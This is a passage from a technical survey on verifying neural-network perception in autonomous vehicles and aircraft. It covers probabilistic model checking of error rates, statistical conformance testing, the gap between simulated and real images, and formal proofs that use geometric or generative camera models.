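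A probabilistic model checker does this for every state and every number of steps. Păsăreanu and colleagues used one called PRISM, which calculates the probability that a model with random transitions eventually reaches an error. A run of 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds. Solving their published model for an aircraft that starts centred and straight gives a 2.6% probability of breaking one of the two requirements within three steps, and an average of about 46 steps before a violation.

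The three-band model gave 15 steps for the same images. In both models, one step carries the aircraft across a whole band, whatever its width, so neither figure predicts how far a real aircraft would get. The models are more useful for comparing designs. For example, Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check on the values inside the network that flags images likely to be misread. Estimates were more accurate on the 82% of images that passed, and the probability of an error in the closed loop fell.

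### Errors that come in runs

The calculation multiplies probabilities from one step to the next, which is valid only if the error at each step is independent of earlier errors given the true state. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the images are independent samples from a fixed distribution. They also assume that errors in position and heading are independent of each other, which would be unnecessary with a single matrix for both outputs.

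On a taxiway, a single cause can make the network misread many images in a row. In the small example, an aircraft in the middle leaves the taxiway only if the network misreads two images in a row and the wind pushes the aircraft both times. Suppose the network misreads one image in ten. The probability of misreading two images in a row is 0.01 if the errors are independent, but 0.1 if they all come from glare that lasts for a whole run.

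Assuming that errors are independent can also make a system look worse than it is. Suppose the aircraft is pushed into the middle 200 times in a run. If errors are independent, a double misreading occurs at least once in 87% of runs. If they come from glare, it occurs in only 10%, because the other runs have no glare.

The check on the network's values depends heavily on the same premise. When an image fails, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten failures in a row. Since 17.9% of images fail, the probability of ten failures in a row under the model is 0.179¹⁰, about 3 in 100 million. But if an image fails because it is getting dark, the next nine will probably fail too.

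Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, confirmed that TaxiNet's errors depend on the light. They split Boeing's images into bright and dark, and found that the network gets the heading band right in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and straight in the dark images, the network returned "centred and pointing left" 621 times and the correct answer 499 times. In the bright images, it made the same error 44 times and was correct 964 times.

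They built a separate matrix for each kind of light, covering both outputs jointly, and calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the line in two periods of 20 steps. Each figure is the worst case over all starting distributions in which the aircraft is centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9.

| Light in the two periods | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
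| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Drawn anew at each step (pooled) | 0.307 |

The pooled row follows the earlier method. Its value of 0.307 is a reasonable rough average for a fleet that taxis in both kinds of light, since it is close to the mean of 0.030 and 0.551. But for a single run, it is ten times the true figure in bright light and little more than half the true figure in the dark.

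The order of the light is usually unknown in advance, so Watson and colleagues also derive a bound that holds for any order. They look for a condition φ on the probabilities of the possible starting states, such as "centred with a probability of at least 0.9", and a number ε with two properties. From any start that satisfies φ, a period of either kind leads to an error with a probability of at most ε. If there is no error, φ also holds at the end of the period. By induction, the probability of an error over k periods is then at most

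1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

The condition φ serves as an inductive invariant, but on probabilities instead of states. The bound grows quickly, reaching 26% after ten periods when ε = 0.03.

Using separate matrices for different conditions reduces the dependence between steps but doesn't remove it. The analysis still assumes that errors within a period are independent, and a long streak of tar that resembles a centre line violates that assumption even in bright light. Building the matrices also requires knowing which conditions matter and having images of each.

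### Intervals on the rates

Even if the errors are independent, the measured rates are only estimates of the true ones. For example, the heading matrix contains a zero because no image of an aircraft pointing left led to the estimate "right". The model therefore gives that error zero probability. But with no such error in 2,101 images, the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%, at 95% confidence.

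In the 2023 case study, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the system's probability of error. The calculation didn't finish within two hours for horizons above N = 4, and it left out transitions with a count of zero.

Another gap, which Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, is that a matrix gives one rate for a whole band of states, although the rate varies within the band. They studied a car that brakes when its network detects an obstacle, and built their perception model in three steps.

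1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin. If all the intervals together are to hold with probability 1 − α, each must hold with probability 1 − α/n, where n is the number of bins. With 20 bins and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval needs 99.75%.
3. Fit a smooth curve for the detection rate against distance, and widen each interval at both ends by the amount that the curve changes within the bin.

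PRISM then finds the lowest and highest probability of a safe stop for rates within the intervals. In a simulation with a known detection rate, this range contained the true probability for every bin width. Without the third step, it did so only for very narrow bins. Narrow bins need less widening, but they contain fewer images and so have wider confidence intervals. The guarantee also assumes that the fitted curve changes within each bin at least as much as the true rate does. Cleaveland and colleagues say this largely held in their tests but leave its theory to future work.

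Intervals also relax the assumption that errors are independent. The worst-case analysis allows a different error rate at every step, so errors may depend on each other as long as the probability of an error, given everything that has happened so far, stays within the interval. But the interval has to be wide enough to cover the changes in the rate, and an interval for sampling error isn't. For TaxiNet's 7,035 images of a straight aircraft, the 95% interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.69. More images from the same mixture of bright and dark conditions would narrow it further, around an average that describes neither condition.

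### Checking the rates in a new environment

A model that uses error rates from one airport may be wrong at another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) combines the proof with a check of its assumptions on data from the deployment site.

The first half resembles the work on the braking car. It turns data from the original environment into intervals for the rates in each tile of the state space. PRISM then calculates the lowest probability of a safe run that the intervals allow. This gives a nested guarantee that, with confidence 1 − α in the data, the probability of a safe run is at least 1 − β.

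For the second half, the engineer collects estimates in the new environment. In each tile, the engineer starts with a prior that treats all sets of error rates as equally likely, updates it with the new counts by Bayes' rule, and draws many sets of rates from the posterior. The share of draws that falls within the original intervals is the confidence that the old model still holds in that tile. If the whole model holds with confidence 1 − γ, the old safety bound holds in the new environment with the same confidence.

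In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint that it could locate only roughly. From the farthest start, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.69. This bound was conservative, since every simulated run in the unchanged environment succeeded. The median confidence across tiles ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 in four data sets from the unchanged environment, and was zero in all ten data sets where the estimates had a large added bias.

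This separation is less impressive than it looks, because Peper and colleagues left out the smaller biases, where the effect on safety was inconclusive and an engineer would most need help. The guaranteed probability is also sensitive to tile size. In a separate comparison, it rose from 0.036 to 0.9998 when the tiles shrank from 1.0 to 0.5 units.

The median is also a weak summary because it ignores the worst half of the tiles, which may be the ones where the system is close to an accident. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data make the minimum very low, and they describe the minimum as the conservative choice. Even the minimum is too high for their theorem, which requires the rates in all tiles to lie within their intervals at once. If each of the 576 tiles in this test had a confidence of 99% and the tiles were independent, the confidence in all the tiles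 at once would be 0.3%.

The framework also assumes independence between steps, since it draws the environment condition anew at each one. The check compares rates tile by tile, so it can't detect a new environment in which the same errors occur equally often but in long runs.

### Choosing between a bound and a rate

A rate contract is preferable when the network can't meet any correct worst-case contract. In the three-band model of TaxiNet, for example, the network returns an unsafe estimate 26% of the time when the aircraft is in the right band and points right, so a worst-case analysis gives no guarantee. Watson and colleagues note that a contract can't quantify how safe the system is when the network doesn't meet it. A rate contract still shows how much a better network or an extra check would help, and which conditions do the most harm. However, a rate contract requires images representative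 of operating conditions and a short enough run.

Even a tiny error rate adds up over a long run. With a one in a million chance of an accident at each step and 20 steps a second, the probability of an accident within about 14 hours is 63%. A guarantee based on an inductive invariant doesn't weaken as the run gets longer. A worst-case contract is also the better choice when errors may persist or when someone may cause them on purpose, for instance by painting a false line, because it doesn't depend on how often bad images occur. Its disadvantage is that a single bad output violates it, even if the network is right most of the time.

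A sequence contract tolerates errors that later estimates correct. But a rule that involves the ground truth is hard to check in operation, and one that uses only the estimates may reject correct estimates.

The two approaches can also be combined, as in the study that ran the TaxiNet monitor with measured error rates. The worst-case assumption keeps the aircraft safe, and the rates only predict how often it will stop. If the rates are wrong, the aircraft stops more often than expected but remains safe, as long as the model of its movement is right. This works on a taxiway, where stopping is a safe response. An aircraft about to touch down can't stop, so if the assumption is violated too late to abandon the landing, the monitor has no safe action.

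## Testing whether a network meets its contract

Engineers rarely have equations for how a network reads photographs, so they test conformance by sampling. They draw a state x and an environment condition e at random from a distribution D, produce the image, run the perception module and check whether the estimate lies in M(x). In 2026, Miao and colleagues still described conformance as a property one validates empirically from inputs and outputs. The share of estimates that pass supports a claim about the probability of conformance under D. The strength of that claim depends on the number of images and how the engineer uses them.

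### Hoeffding's bound and the zero-failure bound

Let p be the true conformance, the probability that a new sample from D gives an estimate that satisfies the contract. Let p̂ be the fraction of N independent samples that conform. p̂ can exceed p by chance, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that it does so by ε or more.

1. Score each sample 1 if it conforms and 0 if not, and call the score X. For any λ > 0, p̂ exceeds p by at least ε exactly when e to the power λ·Σ(X − p) is at least e to the power λNε. A non-negative quantity reaches a level with a probability of at most its mean divided by that level.
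2. Because the samples are independent, the mean of this exponential is a product of N factors, one per sample. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most e to the power λ²/8, since X lies between 0 and 1.
3. The probability is therefore at most e to the power N(λ²/8 − λε). This is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e to the power −2Nε².

Setting the last expression equal to a failure probability δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ:

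p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

Hsieh and colleagues collected at least 300 test images in each cell and chose δ = 0.1, which is 90% confidence. With 300 images, the margin of error is √(ln 10 / 600) ≈ 0.062. If 95% of the images in a cell conform, the lower bound on the true conformance there is therefore 88.8%. The 90% confidence means that the procedure gives too high a bound for at most one sample of images in ten.

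Suppose an engineer wants to show 99.99% conformance and no sampled estimate violates the contract. Then p̂ is 1 and the margin can be at most 0.0001, so Hoeffding's bound requires N = 2.303 / (2 × 0.0001²), or about 115 million images.

The argument is much simpler when the sample contains no failures. If the true conformance rate is p, the probability that N independent estimates all conform is pᴺ. If p were below 0.9999, this probability would be below 0.9999ᴺ, which falls to 0.1 at N = ln 0.1 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 23,025. After that many independent images without a violation, the engineer can claim at least 99.99% conformance with 90% confidence.

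| Conformance to show, 90% confidence, no violation seen | Images by Hoeffding's bound | Images by the zero-failure bound |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11,513 | 230 |
| 99.9% | 1.15 million | 2,302 |
| 99.99% | 115 million | 23,025 |

The gap is so large because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that scores lie between 0 and 1, so it must also cover a network that conforms half the time, when the scores vary most. Their variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. The zero-failure bound uses the actual distribution of the number of violations. It applies only when there are none, but the same reasoning extends to any number of them. With one violation, the engineer needs about 38,900 images for the same claim.

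Raising the confidence from 90% to 99% only doubles the number of images in either column, whereas each additional nine of conformance multiplies it by ten under the zero-failure bound and by a hundred under Hoeffding's.

### Fitting and certifying on the same images

Both bounds hold only if the engineer fixes the contract before drawing the sample. LearnContract, which Li and colleagues used in 2023 and again in the 2025 paper on Lyapunov contracts, violates this condition because it certifies each contract on the same samples it used to learn that contract.

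In an extreme case, a contract might accept, in each of 300 sampled states, only the estimate that the network returned there. All 300 samples satisfy this contract, so the formula would give a certified conformance of 93.8%, yet almost every new estimate would violate it.

The landing contracts are far from this extreme. The claim would be true if the centre were fixed in advance and all states shared a single radius. That radius would be the k-th smallest of n errors. Its true coverage would be below p only if at least k of the n errors were smaller than the radius that covers a share p, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of that. But the algorithm fits both the centre and the radius as functions of the state, which this argument doesn't cover. Because there are 40,000 samples and the functions have few coefficients, the resulting error in coverage is probably small, but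 the paper's proposition doesn't establish that.

In another experiment from 2023, Li and colleagues reused the data even more. They drew 80,000 samples, used the errors to decide which lighting conditions to discard, and refitted the contract to the 62,638 samples that remained after six rounds. The share of samples inside the contract rose from 85.9% to 89.1%. Because they used the same images to choose the conditions, fit the contract and score it, neither figure is a bound on the share of new images that would fall inside the contract.

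The remedy is to fix the contract and the range of conditions first, and only then draw a fresh held-out sample from D to test them. For the landing aircraft, this would add about 34,500 images to the 40,000 used for fitting. Hsieh and colleagues had a separate test set in 2022, so their bound is valid for each cell. The test images must also be new to the network, because it usually makes smaller errors on images it was trained on.

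If the contract fails the test and the engineer revises it, the test set has become fitting data, and the revised contract needs a new test set. An engineer who plans to try five contracts can instead test them all on one set, using δ/5 for each, as long as all five are fixed before anyone looks at the test set.

### From one estimate to a whole run

The soundness theorem assumes that every estimate in a run conforms. If independent estimates each conform with probability 0.999, instead of the 0.99 used earlier, a run of 400 is free of violations with probability 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.67, so about one run in three still contains a violation. For 99.9% of runs to be free of violations, the violation rate per estimate must be about 2.5 in a million, and demonstrating that rate with a failure-free test would take about 920,000 images.

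Video frames aren't independent, so a violation rate of 0.001 per estimate doesn't determine how many runs contain a violation. With 400 estimates per run, the share could be anywhere from 0.1%, if a single cause spoils all 400 estimates in each affected run, to 40%, if no run has more than one violation.

The dependence also reduces the number of independent samples in a test. The 98.6% conformance in the thirty simulated landings comes from 30,000 estimates. If all the estimates were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 0.6 percentage points at 90% confidence, which would support a claim of at least 98% conformance. But only the thirty landings are independent of each other. Applying the inequality to the average of their thirty conformance rates gives a margin of 19.6 points, which supports a claim of at least 79%.

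It is therefore better to treat each run as one sample and check whether all its estimates conformed. When no violation occurs, this gives just as tight a bound as counting estimates. Suppose a test the size of the one by Astorga and colleagues, with 800 runs of 400 estimates each, had found no violations. Counting runs, we could say with 90% confidence that at most 0.29% of runs contain a violation. Counting the 320,000 estimates and assuming they are independent gives the same bound, but the run-based bound needs no assumption about frames.

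An engineer who only wants to know how often accidents happen could ignore the contract and count accidents in complete runs. Testing against the contract is stricter, but each image provides more information. A still image taken at the lane's edge with the car pointing outwards tests the network in the most dangerous state without anyone driving the car into it.

### Which states and conditions the sample contains

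How well a certified figure applies on the road depends on how closely D matches the states and conditions the car will meet. Hsieh and colleagues sampled uniformly, but a car meets some states and conditions more often than others.

The effect of a mismatch can be bounded if its size is known. If no combination of state and condition occurs more than c times as often in operation as under D, the violation rate in operation is at most c times the rate under D. Suppose that 2% of the sample shows night scenes but 30% of the driving is at night, and that nothing else differs. Then c is 15, and a certified compliance rate of 99.99% becomes 99.85%. If the sample contains no fog, no finite c exists and the test gives no guarantee for foggy days. Peper and colleagues wrote in 2025 that none of the contract methods had been investigated under a change in the visual distribution.

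The controller also creates a mismatch, because its actions determine which images come next. For example, the network in the simplified car with the 0.4 m contract might be perfect except when the car is between 0.50 and 0.51 m to one side, where a stain on the road makes it return 0. A uniform sample over the 2.4 m range would show 99.6% conformance. But a car that enters this strip gets an estimate of 0, makes no correction, and so gets the same wrong estimate at the next step. Cars that start between 1.00 and 1.02 m enter the strip after one step. Together with those that start inside it, one car in eighty gets stuck there, and all its estimates from then on violate the contract.

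A change to the controller can therefore invalidate a test of the network, even if the network and the roads stay the same. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses this for controllers that engineers update in rounds. It uses the sensitivity of the closed loop to calculate how far an update can shift the distribution, and widens the safety margins accordingly. A conformance percentage depends on the controller, whereas conformance in every state, as the theorem requires, would not.

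An average can hide poor conformance in one cell of states, just as it can at one sun angle. A network that conforms everywhere in 159 of 160 equally sampled cells and nowhere in the last has an overall conformance of 99.4%. In the comparison by Astorga and colleagues, the balls that averaged 96.4% accuracy over the clean regions reached only 71.4% in the worst region.

The engineer can instead certify each cell, as Hsieh and colleagues did, but their 90% confidence holds for one cell at a time. On the finest grid, up to 16 of the 160 bounds could be wrong on average. For 90% confidence in all 160 together, each cell needs δ = 0.1/160, and the margin for 300 images grows from 0.062 to 0.111. Even with no violations, showing 99.99% in every cell this way would take about 74,000 images per cell, or 11.8 million in all. Each figure would still be an average over the positions, headings and light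 within a cell. A related approach, conformal prediction, uses held-out errors to compute an error bound with a chosen coverage. To deal with the same averaging problem, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets that bound vary with the state.

### Measuring the true state

To check whether an estimate lies in M(x), the engineer has to know x. A simulator gives x exactly, but on a real vehicle x has to come from a more accurate instrument than the camera under test. Hsieh and colleagues suggest using GPS to label images, and Astorga and colleagues propose test sites with special sensors for position and heading.

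The reference instrument's error has to be much smaller than the error the contract allows. If the reference can be off by 0.1 m, an engineer testing the 0.4 m contract can accept an estimate only when it differs from the reference by at most 0.3 m. An ordinary GPS receiver can be several metres off, so it can't confirm that an estimate meets the contract. Confirming that takes a receiver with centimetre accuracy and a survey of the lane's centre.

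Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tracked a model car with four infrared cameras that follow reflective markers. Their mean error in measuring a known distance of 240 mm was 0.4 mm, but the cameras covered an indoor track only a few metres across. Places where engineers can measure the true state this accurately tend to be those least like a public road.

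### Simulated and real images

The conformance figures for the lane-keeping car, the crop-row robot, the landing aircraft and the drone all come from rendered images, so each bound holds for a distribution of rendered images. Hoeffding's inequality gives no guarantee that the network would make the same estimates from real camera images.

Lambertenghi and colleagues compared simulated and real tests by driving the same tracks in four ways: in full simulation, with a real car that receives simulated images, with virtual obstacles added to real images, and entirely in the real world. They had trained one of the two driving systems, a network that turns camera images directly into driving commands, on nearly 180,000 real images from one room. On the harder course in that room, the network left the track in all five simulated runs and in none of the five real ones. In a second room with a different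 floor, background and lane markings, it left the track in all three real runs and in none of the three simulated ones.

In the intermediate set-ups, the real car still failed all five trials with simulated images, but it never failed with real images and virtual obstacles. The simulated images therefore caused the false alarm, not the simulated physics. This is unsurprising because the network learned only from real images, and one trained on both kinds would probably do better in the simulator. The network also produces no percept to compare with a contract, and the car is a small model, so the study shows that the gap can reverse a verdict but not how large the gap would be for LaneNet on a road.

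Their other system located obstacles by clustering lidar points, without a neural network, and failed in four of eight real runs and none of eight simulated ones. That difference could be due to chance, since a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time if both had the same failure rate. But when the planner received the true obstacle positions from the tracking cameras, all eight real runs succeeded. This suggests that the planner and the vehicle were sound and that the simulator did not reproduce errors in perception, which is the part that conformance testing checks.

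Few studies connect these levels. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) classified 235 studies of the gap, of which only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even when simulated images score well for realism, a network may produce different estimates from them than from real ones, and those differences may or may not change the outcome of a run.

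Engineers in industry report the same difficulty. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, reports practitioners' view that a simulation good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception. The practitioners also described compressing networks after development to fit the vehicle's computer, then testing them again in simulation. A conformance figure for the original network doesn't carry over to the compressed one, which may return different estimates for the same images.

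It is sensible to use many simulated images to find the cells and conditions where a network does badly, and only real images to support the claim of conformance. About 2,300 independent real images without a violation show 99.9% conformance for the roads and weather they come from. Collecting that many is feasible for a lane-keeping car, but making them independent is harder, since 2,300 frames from one drive amount to little more than one sample.

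### Failures too rare to test for

For systems whose failure can kill people, the required failure rates are far lower. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate r per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). Showing a rate below one in a billion at 90% confidence therefore takes 2.3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 260,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night, or 260 years for a thousand.

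In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA and, separately, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used arguments of this kind to conclude that testing cannot demonstrate such rates for software. A Bayesian calculation supports the same conclusion. If we start by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after T hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is T/(T + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the probability of another 1,000 is one half. Higher confidence has to come from evidence other than the test, such as a proof or experience with similar systems.

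The problem is milder for road vehicles. According to the 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show that an automated car's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers, and a software change, which would include retraining the network, can require new evidence.

With a perception contract, the solver covers the controller and the dynamics, so the test only has to check that the network's estimates conform to the contract. One hour of driving at 20 estimates a second supplies 72,000 estimates to check. But to keep the probability of any violation in an hour below one in a billion, the violation rate per estimate would have to be below about 1.4 in 100 trillion. Showing this with a failure-free test would take some 170 trillion images, or more than 5,000 years of computing at a millisecond per image.

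Since an isolated violation rarely causes an accident, the network doesn't have to conform this often. But a claim about accidents then depends on how rarely long runs of violations occur, and testing for such runs is no easier. An engineer also can't simply assume that errors are independent. Butler and Finelli objected to that assumption in arguments for flight computers that run several separately written programs, because no feasible test can confirm independence at these rates. Searching for bad images finds failures sooner than random sampling, but it doesn't measure how often they occur.

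This matters more when a failure does more harm. The crop-row robot damages a few plants when it strays. If its owner accepts one such failure per thousand hours, 2,300 hours of field work without a failure would be enough to show with 90% confidence that it meets this limit. Ten robots could complete those hours in about a month of working days.

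## Proving that a network meets its contract with a model of the camera

Testing on sampled images always leaves some states and conditions untested. A proof could cover them all, but it needs a formula for the camera s, which turns the state x and the environment conditions e into an image. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to describe the range of real images mathematically. Several groups therefore write a model ŝ of the camera and prove their results about h(ŝ(x, e)) instead of h(s(x, e)).

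The image model also reduces the number of inputs. Even a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values. With ŝ in front of the network, the inputs are only the state and a few numbers for the conditions, and an engineer can give a range for each.

### Carrying bounds from states to estimates

Suppose the simplified car has a camera with two pixels. When the car is to the right of the centre line, the line appears on the left of the image, so the left pixel gets brighter and the right pixel darker as the offset d grows. Let e be a change in the light, between −0.1 and 0.1. The image model is

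left = 0.5 + 0.4d + e and right = 0.5 − 0.4d + e

and each formula is accurate to within 0.02. The network is a single neuron:

z = max(0, 1.25·(left − right))

The contract allows an error of 0.4 m. The simplest way to check it for every offset from 0.4 to 0.8 m in any light is to compute an interval for each quantity in turn.

1. The left pixel lies between 0.54 and 0.94, and the right pixel between 0.06 and 0.46.
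2. Their difference lies between 0.08 and 0.88.
3. The estimate z lies between 0.10 and 1.10 m.

These intervals allow an estimate of 1.10 m for a car at 0.4 m, an error of 0.7 m. The check is inconclusive because the intervals allow bright light on one pixel and dim light on the other at the same moment.

Linear bounds avoid this by keeping each pixel as a function of d and e. The left pixel lies between 0.48 + 0.4d + e and 0.52 + 0.4d + e, and the right pixel between 0.48 − 0.4d + e and 0.52 − 0.4d + e. Subtracting the right pixel from the left cancels the light term e and leaves 0.8d ± 0.04. The estimate is therefore within 0.05 m of d, and the neuron conforms for all these offsets.

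Intervals can also prove the contract if the verifier splits the range of offsets into small cells. They bound the error by w + 0.3 m on a cell of width w, so cells 5 cm wide are small enough. But a state with several dimensions needs too many cells, so verifiers tend to use linear bounds instead.

The max in the neuron creates a kink at zero input. The kink doesn't matter for offsets between 0.4 and 0.8 m, where the neuron's input is always positive. For offsets from −0.2 to 0.2 m, the input s = 1.25·(left − right) lies between −0.25 and 0.25, so the verifier encloses the neuron's output between two lines, 0 below and 0.5s + 0.125 above. It can then prove only that the error is at most 0.25 m, although the true maximum is 0.2 m. This gap is harmless here, but a large network has many thousands of such neurons, and the gap grows from layer to layer. A verifier can narrow it by treating the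 two straight pieces of a neuron as separate cases, but each neuron it splits this way doubles the number of cases.

Between −0.7 and −0.5 m the neuron always returns 0, so its error is at least 0.5 m and one simulated image from that range disproves conformance. A verifier proves conformance in some cells, disproves it in others, and leaves the rest unresolved when its bounds are too loose or it runs out of time.

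Most published studies propagate the bounds on the estimate through the controller and the dynamics to the next state, so they verify the whole loop without an explicit perception contract.

### Image models built from geometry

Santa Cruz and Shoukry showed in *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) that a runway is simple enough to draw by formula. They used the standard pinhole camera model, in which light from each point travels in a straight line through a single hole onto the image. They represented the runway by its two edge lines and made a pixel white if a line crossed it.

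They wanted to write this camera as a neural network with fixed weights, so that an ordinary verifier could handle it together with the controller. But a pinhole camera divides by distance, which a network of ReLU neurons (those that compute max(0, s)) can't do exactly. So they described the aircraft's state by where the ends of a runway edge appear in the image. In these coordinates, whether a line crosses a pixel depends only on the signs of a few linear expressions, and ReLU neurons can compute that.

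Each line needs 68 neurons per pixel, so a 16 × 16 pixel image with two lines needs 34,816 neurons, while the controller that Santa Cruz and Shoukry verified has 256. For an image as large as LaneNet's, each line would need almost nine million neurons.

They divided the states into 4,096 regions and calculated that the controller's command could deviate by up to 1.1 radians per second of pitch from its value at the centre of a region before the aircraft might reach an unsafe state. The verifier PeregriNN then checked that the network stayed within this limit, taking an average of 76 seconds per region, or about three and a half days for all of them on one machine. The limit is in effect a contract on commands instead of estimates, and at 63° per second it is very loose. The property required only that the aircraft avoid one unsafe configuration for 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, so verifying it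 does not prove that the aircraft lands.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, handle scenes with several moving parts, such as a simulated pair of linked arms. They cut the picture into parts and treat each arm's turning as a rotation of its part. The tool DeepG gives each pixel lower and upper bounds that are linear in the angle. A modified version of CROWN blends the parts and carries the bounds through the controller, a six-layer network that maps pixels directly to actions.

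Bounding one image took from 0.12 seconds for a pendulum at 10 × 10 pixels to 26 seconds for the linked arms at 100 × 100. The method computes a box for each of the next few steps that contains every state the system can reach. The boxes widen with each step, and for the linked arms they widened fastest at the highest resolution, possibly because each resolution had its own controller. Rotating a flat picture also works only for objects whose shape stays the same as they move through the image, so it wouldn't work for a parked car seen from a passing one.

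Both studies replace the percept with a command. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) instead bounds the error of the pose estimate, which gives a perception contract with the same radius in every state. The network estimates the camera's position and orientation relative to a flat object of known shape, either a road sign or a miniature set of runway markings. The image model projects the object's corners onto the image and colours each pixel according to whether it lies inside the outline.

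They don't push bounds through the network. They run it on a grid of camera poses, 1.58 million for the sign and 5.83 million for the markings, and then allow for the poses in between:

error ≤ ε + η + η·L₁·L₂

Here ε is the largest error on the grid and η is the grid step, 50 mm for position. L₁ limits how much the image can change per millimetre of camera movement, and L₂ limits how much the estimate can change per unit of change in the image. For the sign, the position bound is 375 + 50 + 8 ≈ 434 mm, and a similar sum gives a rotation bound of 21.8°. For the markings, the bounds are 2.03 m and 31.5° with the camera only 1.2 to 4 m away, and few controllers could tolerate such errors.

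The last term is also wrong. Santa Cruz and colleagues use 0.165 for the product L₁·L₂, so moving the camera by 1 m could change the estimate by at most 165 mm. But no error on the grid exceeds 375 mm, so the estimates for a camera 0.5 m and 1.5 m from the sign must differ by at least 250 mm. The mistake is probably in L₁, which they set to 1. A black-and-white image changes abruptly when a pixel flips, however small the camera movement, so no finite L₁ exists. An accurate estimator needs a product of at least about 1, and a product of 1 would raise the bound for the sign to 475 mm. The errors on the grid are still valid, but the guarantee between grid points needs a different argument, such as a limit on how many pixels can flip between neighbouring poses.

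### Generative networks in place of the camera

Geometric models describe painted lines well but dirt, shadows and skid marks badly. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) instead learned the image model from examples, using a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator, which produces images, against a second network that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. This makes the generator's images more realistic.

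Their system is an aircraft that taxis by a wing camera, with the image reduced to 8 × 16 grey pixels. The generator receives the aircraft's position and heading and two further numbers, the latent variables, which account for differences between images taken in the same state. Joined to the steering network, it forms a network with four inputs instead of 128. The proof then has three stages:

1. Divide the states into cells, and use a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angle possible in each.
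2. Find all the cells that the aircraft could enter next with any angle in that range.
3. Work backwards from the edge of the runway to mark every cell from which the aircraft might leave it.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and settles near its centre for every image the generator can produce. They first had to train a simpler generator to imitate a large one, because most verifiers accepted only plain ReLU networks. Training a simple generator directly against the discriminator produced images with too little variety, which would have made the proof easier but covered fewer real images.

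Researchers disagree about how much variety an image model should have. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes the latent variables, on the grounds that they introduce spurious differences between images, and produces exactly one image per state. This tightens the bounds, but conformance has to hold under every condition in E, and one image per state represents only one.

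Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep the variation but make each latent variable a physical quantity, such as a property of the lighting, with a stated range. A proof over these ranges therefore covers known physical conditions, whereas a range for a GAN's latent variable corresponds to no particular weather. The proof also holds when the conditions change at every step.

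They tested the model on a simulated car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a 32 × 32 colour image, and a second chooses how hard to brake. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and simulated random runs from each one to look for collisions. For the remaining cells, they bounded the states the car could reach, splitting cells where necessary, and worked backwards from the collision where the forward bounds were too loose. After 550 hours on one high-end graphics processor, they had proved 4,677 cells safe and found a collision in 3,498. Almost all of the other 1,825 were still queued for analysis.

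Most of the collisions have little to do with perception. With the study's constants, the car can brake at no more than 7.9 m/s², so it needs at least 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. Even with full braking, it can't stop in time from about 32% of the starting states, and 35% of the cells contained a collision.

| Study | Images | States covered | What was proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Cruz and Shoukry | 16 × 16, black and white | Pitch, height and distance of a landing aircraft | Avoids one unsafe configuration for 2 seconds |
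| Katz and colleagues | 8 × 16, grey | Up to 10 m from the centre line, heading within 10° | Stays on the runway and settles near its centre |
| Estornell and colleagues | Up to 100 × 100, colour | Small ranges of starting angles and positions | Bounds on the states reached over several steps |
| Santa Cruz and colleagues | 640 × 480, black and white | Camera 0.35 to 1.5 m from a sign, or 1.2 to 4 m from markings | Bound on the error, with a gap between grid points |
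| Akinwande and colleagues | 32 × 32, colour | Up to 60 m from an obstacle, at up to 30 m/s | Stops in time from 47% of the cells |

### The size of network that verifiers can handle

The distance network in the braking study has 98,000 parameters, while the ResNet-18 that steers the crop-row robot has about 11 million. LaneNet's images contain 128 times as many values as the 32 × 32 images.

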